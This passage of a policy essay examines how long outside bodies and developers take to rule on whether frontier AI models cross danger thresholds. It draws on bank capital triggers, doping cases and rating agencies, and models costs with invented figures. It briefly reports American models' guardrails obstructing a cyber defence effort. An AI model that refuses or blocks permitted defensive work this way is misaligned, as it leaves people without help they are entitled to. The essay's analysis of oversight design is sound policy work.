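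His plan is stricter than the others about models used inside companies. A model must pass the tests before a developer can deploy it, even if only the developer's staff would use it. In Hassabis's and OpenAI's plans, the main test comes before public release, although OpenAI would also have certified assessors periodically examine powerful internal models.

Thomas sets a deadline for rules but not for verdicts. If the federal supervisor asks for a rule on a new danger and the body fails to produce a good one in time, the supervisor can write the rule itself. But if the body's staff take four months to test a model, the developer can only complain. A deadline for test results would fit easily into his plan, though he would have to decide what happens if the body misses it.

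The plan also allows quick changes to the tests. FINRA's minor rule changes take effect when it publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. In April, Thomas suggested treating new AI benchmarks the same way. That would help the tests keep up with the models, but a change that made a test easier could take effect just as quickly. It would be safer to let stricter tests start at once and make looser ones wait for approval.

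According to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), FINRA asked the SEC in November to let industry representatives hold a majority on its board. This would end the independent majority that followed a 1996 enforcement action against FINRA's predecessor. If Congress wanted an AI body to keep an independent majority, it would have to write that requirement into law. Otherwise, the body and its supervisor could later agree to drop it.

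### The White House draft

The Trump administration considered a similar body over the summer. In July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) described it as an independent regulator that would vet models with input from the industry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the idea. Kahn reported that the SEC would oversee the body, but by September Gadinis described a version that would report to a Treasury official (*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, 2026). If the body followed FINRA's example, the industry would pay for it.

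Officials circulated a draft executive order, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The order stalled in August, and Stan reports that it had not won enough support inside the administration. The companies then turned to a body of their own. On September 14, President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

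Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the post shows what is wrong with any federal agency for AI, because the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* would let the president fire its head. Senator John Thune, for example, wants an office that could block a model's release. The president could press its director to judge one company's model slowly and another's quickly.

Gadinis would instead follow the example of accounting. In 1973 the profession's own bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards. The SEC later refused to recognise the committee's rules unless the committee changed. In 2001 the members of a new board gave up their ties to accounting firms and worked full-time for salaries from a foundation they did not control. Securities regulators gained a veto over appointments in 2009.

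This is a good model of independence, but achieving it took 28 years and a refusal by the SEC. The companies' own standards authority might be just as slow to give up control unless a government had something to withhold from it.

### A deadline that releases the model

OpenAI's plan is the only one of the three with a rule for late evaluations. CAISI would have to test the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but could not block anything. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff, hardware or anything else, the developer could release the model "without penalty".

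This is a deemed verdict in the developer's favour. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that the rule "binds least when capacity is thinnest". Suppose Congress allows CAISI 30 days to judge a model, CAISI has one team, and a thorough test takes 20 days. If three models arrive a month apart, the team can test them all. If they arrive on the same day, it can finish only one in time, and the developers may release the other two untested. CAISI would need three teams to test all three in time, although most of them would have little to do when few models arrive.

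A developer might also cause the delay, for instance by handing over a model that CAISI's computers can't easily run. OpenAI's list of acceptable causes ends with "other constraints", which could cover this. Congress could prevent it by starting the clock only when CAISI has everything it needs for the test.

Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. Using the two-threshold model's invented numbers, a two-week extension is worthwhile for any AI model above society's 10% line, but for one at 2% it would cost $20 million to prevent $4 million of expected harm. The best rule may be to run a short first round of tests on every AI model and extend the deadline only for those that look worrying.

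An advantage of OpenAI's default is that CAISI can't block a model indefinitely, without giving a reason, by never finishing its review. Khan accepts that keeping a single government censor out of the decision is a legitimate aim, but points out that it leaves the system with no way to stop a release. A company could still release a model after a published warning, and a lawsuit after a catastrophe would not undo the damage.

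Anthropic made a different proposal eight days after OpenAI. According to Khan, it proposed tests like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, with a government able to block the release of a model that failed or reverse the release afterwards. The power to reverse a release is useful when a verdict comes late, but a government can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

OpenAI's plan also has no starting date. Compulsory testing would begin "once CAISI has sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity", and OpenAI does not say who would decide when it does. CAISI was not close to that point in the summer. Kahn reports that its director resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its original choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implied about $100 million a year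 for CAISI, and thinks hiring experts would be harder than paying for computers.

### Licensed verifiers

Other reformers want the government to license private companies to check AI developers. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets", and to Dean Ball. A non-profit called Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation. The state would choose the safety outcomes, and independent verification organisations would compete to certify that developers meet them. Supporters argue that these organisations would understand the technology better than a government agency and update their standards faster.

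Some legislatures have taken this up:

- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers, who would audit their handling of risk and report to federal overseers.
- Connecticut passed a law in the spring that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five verifiers in a pilot lasting several years. Their certificates would help a company in court without fully shielding it.
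- California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a shield against some lawsuits. It failed this session.
- Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

LawAI objects that developers would usually choose and pay their verifiers, as bond issuers choose and pay rating agencies. If a certificate protects a company from lawsuits, the company wants it soon, and verifiers may compete by being quick as well as lenient. But if the company can keep selling a model during an audit, it would prefer a slow verifier.

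Khan finds the same conflict in the yearly audits that OpenAI proposes, and suggests changing auditors regularly and having someone other than the developer select them. She also asks whether a market is necessary. Private assessors make sense when the government has too much work to do itself, but there are only about five leading developers. Government staff could assess them directly, which might be faster to set up and would mean that developers don't pay their own assessors.

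In his April article, Thomas argues that the government would have to run its own tests to check a verifier's results, duplicating the verifier's work. Under Ball's plan, every member of a private governing body could lose its legal protection if one member's lapse led the government to decertify the body. This gives members a reason to watch one another, but Thomas doubts this feature because a government might hesitate to punish several innocent companies for one company's failure, much as exchanges hesitate to delist a company for a small breach.

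### Compulsory insurance

LawAI would rather make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer loses its own money if it misjudges a model, while a verifier paid by the developer does not. The insurer could also respond quickly to bad news about a model by raising the premium or refusing cover.

The weakness of relying on insurers is that they can't cover the full cost of a catastrophe. Thomas notes that the whole pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, with the US government providing a further layer above that. In the two-threshold model, a dangerous AI model has a 1% chance each week of causing a $10 billion loss. An insurer liable for $500 million would expect to lose $5 million a week on a model it knew to be dangerous, so it might charge a little more than that. Withdrawing the model would cost the developer $10 million a week, so the developer would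 pay the premium and keep the model in use.

Insurance would therefore stop such a model only if the insurer refused to cover it at any price and the law banned uninsured models. An insurer might refuse, since it earns little from one policy and can lose a great deal, but it would need good information to decide. Thomas points out that cyber insurers struggled for decades because the data was secret, hard to interpret and soon out of date. In recent years they have reduced their customers' risk, mostly by insisting on basic measures such as prompt software updates. AI insurers could probably make careless developers adopt ordinary precautions sooner than they could judge whether a new model had crossed a threshold.

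### What the law already requires

Three US states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. Gadinis notes that since January, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. The state's Senate Bill 53 also requires summaries of their risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act takes the same general approach. According to Lehane, Illinois added a requirement for independent verification of key disclosures.

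The 15-day limit applies to incidents, not to how long a developer may take to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Outside verification doesn't limit that time either. A verifier can confirm that a published statement is accurate, but the developer has no conclusion to publish until it makes that decision.

The European Union relies more on a default than on a deadline. Its Code of Practice, which American companies have also signed, requires developers to determine that the risks are acceptable before they proceed. Outsiders don't fully control the details because, according to Thomas, the EU's AI Act leaves technical standards to private bodies whose members come mostly from industry.

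OpenAI wants a federal law that would replace the state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could cancel the state laws on the day the federal law passes, years before CAISI is ready to test anything. Defining the terms alone can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later the government still hadn't settled the definition of an incident that companies must report. A federal law could avoid the gap by keeping each state's rules in force until the federal test that replaces them is running.

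### When waiting harms the developer

Once a model needs an outside body's approval, delay can hurt its developer and the people who would have used it. No such body has a track record yet, so the dangers below are predictions based on incentives.

Competitors have the clearest motive to delay a new model. Suppose the model would earn $10 million a week, half of it from customers who would otherwise pay a competitor. Each week of delay is then worth $5 million to competitors. Rivalry, which Thomas counts as a strength of self-regulation, could therefore lead them to ask for one more test. The board in his plan also hears appeals, so industry governors could vote on a competitor's model. They would need some independent governors' votes to win, and Congress could add a further safeguard by barring industry governors from voting on individual models.

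Foreign developers would have less protection. Thomas would make them follow the body's rules without giving them votes or seats, partly because their staff could not get security clearances. That is a reasonable precaution, but every industry governor could gain from a long delay to a Chinese model, and nobody on the board would represent its developer. Hassabis would also let his standards body coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers, which would benefit whichever company was ahead when it began.

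An evaluator that charges by the day has a smaller stake but more control over the schedule. Ten engineers at $1 million a year each cost about $770,000 for four weeks. If a fifth of the evaluator's bill is profit, four extra weeks earn it roughly $190,000, while the developer loses $40 million in sales. A fixed fee removes the incentive to delay but creates an incentive to rush, since the evaluator keeps more of the money if it finishes early. The contract could fix the fee and list the tests in advance, and require someone other than the evaluator to approve any extra tests.

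A public agency doesn't earn more by taking longer, but it may never be blamed for waiting. The public will know if it clears a model that then helps someone attack a hospital, but may not notice if it holds back a model that would have helped the hospital find its weak points. Suppose the agency counts half of any harm but only a tenth of the cost of delay. In the two-threshold model, it would hold back any model with more than a 2% chance of being dangerous, while the best threshold for society is 10%. Blocking a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous would cost $10 million a week and prevent only $5 million of expected harm.

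Too much caution can reduce safety. Lehane argues that governments and operators of critical infrastructure need the strongest models quickly to defend themselves. Kahn's newsletter lists a report that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model during an automated cyberattack because the guardrails on American ones had obstructed its defence. A defender waiting for a model's release is in much the same position, although the obstacle in that case was safeguards rather than a late verdict.

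OpenAI's automatic permission would protect developers from such an agency, but it would also allow some models to be released untested. A milder rule would require the agency to justify each extension in writing, naming the test it is waiting for and the date it expects a result. The developer could then ask a court to end a delay that had no purpose. This summer's federal reviews could not have met that standard if, as ARI wrote, officials had not specified their criteria.

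## Which safeguards shortened the delay

The safeguards with the best record took control of timing away from the body making the decision. Fixed triggers led US supervisors to close failing banks sooner, and outside reviewers sped up one part of doping cases in athletics. Moving a verdict to an outside body isn't enough to make it prompt, and changing who pays has a weaker record. No AI safeguard has existed long enough to show that it speeds up verdicts.

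The table compares the earlier cases and adds US bank supervision, where Congress introduced fixed triggers in 1991.

| Case | Who decided | What delay gained | Default while undecided | Form of delay | How it came to light | Repair | Evidence that the repair worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage ratings, 2006–07 | S&P managers and committees | Fees on new deals | Old grade stands | Not testing, not concluding | Subpoenaed messages | Liability, supervision | Mixed, and none on mortgage downgrades |
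| US share listings | The exchange | Listing and trading fees | Shares keep trading | Long grace periods and appeals | Public notices | Price triggers, suspension during appeals | Shorter by design, too new to measure |
| Athletics, 2011–14 | IAAF officials | Bribes, a scandal-free championships | Athlete competes | Not acting on experts' findings | A complaint and a documentary | Anonymous outside review, separate unit | Faster blood review only |
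| Cycling, 1999 | UCI leaders | A star and a better image | Rider races | Waiving a strict rule | Independent commission | Separate anti-doping foundation | Poor, since leaders kept interfering |
| Chinese swimmers, 2021 | CHINADA | Medal contenders | Swimmers compete | Private clearance | Disclosure in 2024 | Expert opinion, written decision open to appeal | None yet, starts in 2027 |
| Kamila Valieva, 2021–22 | RUSADA | A star at the Olympics | She skates once the suspension ends | Missing a deadline | News during the Games | WADA appeals the missing decision | A Russian ruling two months later |
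| OpenAI's Astra | OpenAI's leaders | Time to finish safeguards | Restricted internal use | Possibly not concluding | OpenAI's own notices | Provisional controls | Controls began within a day |
| Anthropic's research threshold | Anthropic's leaders | Fewer duties | Models stay in use | Possibly changing the yardstick | Published policy log | Outside reviews | More disclosure, no proof of speed |
| US banks before 1991 | Bank supervisors | No fees, perhaps reputation | Bank stays open | Patience with failing banks | Mass failures | Capital triggers, 90-day limit | Faster closures, but late triggers |

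### Who pays and who decides

When S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its grades rose to match Moody's, so payment can bias a verdict. There is much less evidence that removing the payment speeds up a verdict. Egan-Jones, which investors pay, usually downgraded companies first until about 2002, but S&P was months faster in later fraud cases. Bank supervisors in the 1980s were not selling anything, yet they let failing banks stay open. An independently funded AI evaluator would therefore need a deadline as well as access to unreleased models.

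The best evidence for moving a decision to a separate body comes from athletics, where the reviewers in Montreal worked quickly and didn't know whose blood they were judging. But in cycling, the UCI's leaders kept interfering for five years after they had moved anti-doping work into a foundation. The Montreal unit also handled only the first steps of a case, and Liliya Shobukhova's case stalled later, after the experts had agreed. A body judging AI safety would therefore need control of every step from the first test to the announcement, and a budget that developers can't cut. Some of its reviews could also be anonymous, since a reviewer can grade a model's test answers without knowing which company built the model.

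### A fixed trigger for failing banks

A bank's capital is what its owners would have left if it sold its assets at their stated value and repaid its debts. A bank with $100 million of assets and $95 million of debts has $5 million of capital, or 5% of its assets. If it loses $3 million on bad loans, its capital falls to $2 million, or about 2% of its remaining $97 million of assets.

*Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the inspectors general of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, reports that 1,617 US banks and 1,295 savings and loan institutions closed or needed financial help between 1980 and 1994, at a cost of $197.6 billion. Supervisors had often worked with troubled banks for long periods, hoping the banks would grow out of their problems. Deposit insurance made this patience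 expensive, because the owners of a nearly bankrupt bank keep the profit if a gamble succeeds, while the insurance fund pays if it fails.

In 1991 GAO, Congress's audit office, examined 72 banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. It found that supervisors should have been more forceful in 37 cases, and it blamed their wide discretion and preference for cooperation. The same year, the Treasury reported that it was difficult, if not impossible, to tell whether supervisors had improperly delayed using their powers. A fixed rule deals with both problems because it limits how long supervisors can wait and lets outsiders see when they are late.

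Congress passed one that December. It sorts banks into five categories, here with the levels that applied in 2006.

| Category | Capital as a share of assets | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% or more | No deposits through brokers without the FDIC's permission |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | No dividends, limits on growth, a plan to rebuild capital |
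| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Limits on executives' pay, and further steps such as raising capital or dismissing managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less | Closure within 90 days, with narrow exceptions |

A bank's category also depends on two other ratios, which give more weight to riskier assets. A bank drops a category if it falls short on any of the three. The mandatory restrictions take effect without a decision by the supervisor.

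The law also makes it harder for supervisors to keep waiting. According to govinfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, a supervisor who wants an alternative to closing a critically undercapitalised bank must get the FDIC's agreement and write down why the alternative is better. That permission expires after 90 days unless the supervisor justifies it again.

The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the rule's first serious test. Supervisors closed banks promptly, shutting 105 of the 117 critically undercapitalised banks within 90 days and the other 12 within 129. The inspectors general also found that banks had more equity one quarter before they failed than in 1980–94. The median bank's equity was 1.76% of its assets, compared with −1.03% in the earlier period, when the median bank's debts already exceeded its assets.

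Even so, failed banks cost the insurance fund about 25% of their assets, compared with 21% in the earlier period. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) found that all 270 banks that failed after falling into the lower categories caused losses. Relative to assets, these losses were similar to those from failed banks that had never triggered the rule. The severe recession explains some of the damage, so the losses don't prove that the rule was useless.

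The capital trigger's main weakness was that capital fell late, because banks record a loss only after loans go bad, and often only after an examiner insists. Among 120 failed banks, examiners had given a poor overall rating a median of 275 days before failure, but the capital trigger came a median of only 107 days before. Of 108 banks that the inspectors general checked, 20 fell straight from one of the top two capital categories to the lowest. Banks also reported their own capital. Half of the FDIC-supervised banks with the worst rating had to make material corrections to their reports, and these generally lowered the capital they had reported.

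In 1991, GAO proposed that the first trigger respond to risky practices before capital fell. Congress ordered numerical standards for loan quality and earnings but dropped that requirement in 1994 over concern about the burden on banks. Supervisors then wrote guidelines that let them choose when to act, and most of them rarely used these powers.

The same problem returned in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed at an estimated cost of $22.5 billion, though both had strong capital at the end of 2022. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) recounts that examiners had been reporting weaknesses since 2018. The Federal Reserve began an informal enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank in July 2022 but had not finished it when the bank failed eight months later. The FDIC took enforcement action against Signature the day before it closed.

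GAO wants Congress to add triggers based on other warning signs. FDIC officials warned that the signs of past crises might not predict the next one. That objection is even stronger for AI, where the dangers are newer. Federal Reserve officials defended their loose procedures for escalating a concern by saying that more specific criteria could leave examiners too little discretion when new risks emerge. But a trigger can require examiners to act once it is met and still leave them free to act sooner.

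The AI equivalent of the capital ratio would be a preset test score. It would need to be paired with an earlier trigger for provisional safeguards, such as a score on part of a dangerous task. Someone other than the developer should calculate both scores, and replace a test once models score so highly that it no longer distinguishes between them.

### Deadlines and silence

The 90-day closures support fixed deadlines, but a doping case in sport shows that a deadline alone may achieve little. WADA sent Russia's anti-doping agency a formal notice about Valieva in October 2022, and the agency still missed the November 4 deadline (RNZ, 2022). A Russian ruling came in January 2023, after WADA had treated the silence as an acquittal and gone to court. The order of events suggests that treating silence as a verdict mattered more than setting a date.

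Deadlines also fail when the body making the decision can extend them or determine when they start. Nasdaq extended one company's time until 490 days had passed, and Anthropic's 30-day limit for reporting a riskier internal model starts only when Anthropic decides that the model is riskier. For AI, the deadline should run from an event that an outsider can date, such as the end of a scheduled test.

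When a deadline passes without a ruling on an AI model, the default verdict should disadvantage whoever controls the evidence. If the developer is withholding its test results, the default should be "crossed". But if an outside evaluator has everything it needs and is slow, that rule would punish the developer for the evaluator's delay. OpenAI's proposal to release the model when the government misses its deadline avoids this unfairness but abandons the test, so a short extension with safeguards would be better.

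### Restrictions before the verdict

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best AI example of a provisional measure. OpenAI paused non-compliant work within a day of its first conclusion, and a White House official told Axios that the company had volunteered its plans to delay the release. When OpenAI gave its final verdict 26 days later, it was still holding back some smaller training runs. The restrictions therefore protected people during the wait, but they don't prove that the wait was short.

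Such a measure can fail when people close to the decider are able to remove or narrow it. A Russian committee lifted Valieva's suspension after one day, and she skated in Beijing. S&P's managers approved only some of the warnings that their staff had asked for in February 2007.

An AI rule should therefore make the safeguards start automatically and let only an outside body lift them early. The developer would need a quick way to object. Under anti-doping rules that the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) applies, an athlete can get a provisional hearing before a suspension or soon after it starts.

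### A second party with power to act

A second body's right to decide or appeal matters most when the first wants to stay silent. It helped in Valieva's case and in that of the US sprinter Erriyon Knighton, where WADA and World Athletics appealed a lenient American ruling. WADA had the same right in the case of the 23 Chinese swimmers but chose not to use it. NBC Sports' *Kamila Valiyeva doping case goes to Court of Arbitration for Sport* describes WADA's power over stalled cases as "rarely used".

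An appeal can also be slow. In Valieva's case, the court didn't finish its hearing until November 2023 (CAS, 2023), and it ruled about 14 months after WADA appealed. Without a provisional suspension, an appeal that long would leave a dangerous AI model in use for more than a year.

The second party needs checking too. New Zealand's anti-doping rules, in the Sport Integrity Commission's *Article 13*, let people appeal against some of WADA's decisions, but the court considers only whether the decision was arbitrary. In AI, the second party would need the test results as soon as the developer has them, funding that the developer can't withhold, and a duty to explain in writing any decision not to appeal. Giving two bodies the right to appeal would reduce the damage if one of them became afraid to use it.

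### Dated evidence, audits and liability

Dated records made it possible to measure the delays in the older cases, including S&P's 153 days and the 854 days in Shobukhova's case. Because investigators obtained the dates years later, these cases show that records help expose delay, but not that publishing them promptly would have prevented it.

Whether a case looks late also depends on the starting date. Sergey Kirdyapkin's case looks late when measured from his abnormal samples, but not when measured from the experts' reports. An AI developer should publish both when it ran each important test and when its leaders discussed the result. It should also lodge the records with an outsider at the time, because an interested party could otherwise backdate them, as happened with Lance Armstrong's prescription.

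Banking has the strongest example of a later audit. When a failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, the supervisor's inspector general must normally report within six months on what went wrong. These reviews supplied the comparison between 275 and 107 days, but they have had less effect on the rule itself. GAO reported that Congress had not acted on its proposal by February 2026, and that the Federal Reserve was still evaluating its procedures in August.

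Bank audits start from an obvious failure, but a late AI verdict may never cause one. Auditors of AI developers should therefore examine a random sample of models, including some that passed. If they looked only at disasters, they would also miss cases where the verdict came too soon.

Liability has a mixed record. S&P became better at detecting fraud after 2008, but false warnings on corporate bonds also became more common. Fear of investors' lawsuits may have encouraged Anthropic to disclose its research threshold in its share-sale documents, though readers can't tell from the disclosure when the company first expected to cross that threshold.

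A narrower penalty could apply only to unexplained delays between the evidence and the verdict. In the two-threshold model's example, a company that waits once the danger reaches 10% saves $10 million a week and bears $2 million of the expected harm, so a fine of $8 million a week would remove its gain. If auditors caught only half of such delays, the fine would have to be $16 million a week. Unlike a penalty for every missed danger, this fine wouldn't punish a developer that investigated promptly and was wrong.

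### An ambiguous result on day 0

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model already in use gets an ambiguous test result, and there is a 20% chance, given the evidence, that it has crossed its threshold. As before, a dangerous model without safeguards does $100 million of harm a week on average, and full safeguards cost $10 million a week and prevent all of it. Provisional safeguards, such as closer monitoring and a block on the riskiest uses, cost $4 million a week and prevent 80% of the harm. A decisive test takes 21 days once the developer starts it.

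If the chance of danger is 20%, doing nothing costs society $20 million a week on average, full safeguards cost $10 million, and provisional safeguards cost $8 million, including the harm they don't prevent. Provisional safeguards are the cheapest choice when the chance of danger is between 5% and 30%.

Under today's practice, nobody sets a date. The developer asks for several smaller studies, starts the decisive test on day 49 and gives its verdict on day 70. It mostly decides for itself whether to add provisional safeguards in the meantime, as OpenAI did with Astra.

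With a 28-day deadline where silence counts as "not crossed", the developer says nothing and the model is officially cleared on day 28. The developer has no reason to start the decisive test, so the true result isn't known until the next scheduled assessment, on day 91.

If the deadline stays the same but silence counts as "crossed", provisional safeguards begin on day 0. The developer pays for them every week and will face full safeguards from day 28, so it starts the decisive test immediately and has the answer on day 21.

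| Rule | Cost by day 91 if the model is dangerous | Cost of a false alarm | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's practice, no precautions | $1,030 million | $0 | $206 million |
| Today's practice, voluntary provisional safeguards | $270 million | $40 million | $86 million |
| Silence means "not crossed" | $1,300 million | $0 | $260 million |
| Silence means "crossed", result on day 21 | $172 million | $12 million | $44 million |
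| Silence means "crossed", result on day 42 | $186 million | $36 million | $66 million |

The two rules with no false-alarm costs have the highest average costs, because under them nobody acts on real alarms. The deadline also lowers false-alarm costs compared with voluntary safeguards, because it ends the uncertainty after three weeks instead of ten.

If a developer had ten ambiguous results a year and eight of the models were safe, false alarms would still cost it and its users $96 million a year, or $288 million if every decisive test took until day 42. People with no connection to the danger would bear some of that cost. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra's safeguards could interrupt work unrelated to cybersecurity, and that tasks running through other companies' software would stop.

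Very small doubts should therefore not trigger the provisional safeguards. If the chance of danger were only 2%, the safeguards would cost $4 million a week to prevent $1.6 million of expected harm. Running the decisive test at once would still be worthwhile, but without the safeguards.

A developer could avoid the stricter rule by never running the first test, or by declaring "not crossed" on day 27 after a weak test. An outsider should therefore schedule the first test and have the right to appeal a "not crossed" verdict that lacks good evidence.

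An honest developer may also need more time. Congress could follow the bank rule's method and allow an extension only if it has written reasons, a second body's agreement and an expiry date. If the test took until day 42, a two-week extension under provisional safeguards would cut the cost of a false alarm from $36 million to $24 million but raise the cost of a real danger from $186 million to $214 million. The average cost would fall from $66 million to $62 million.
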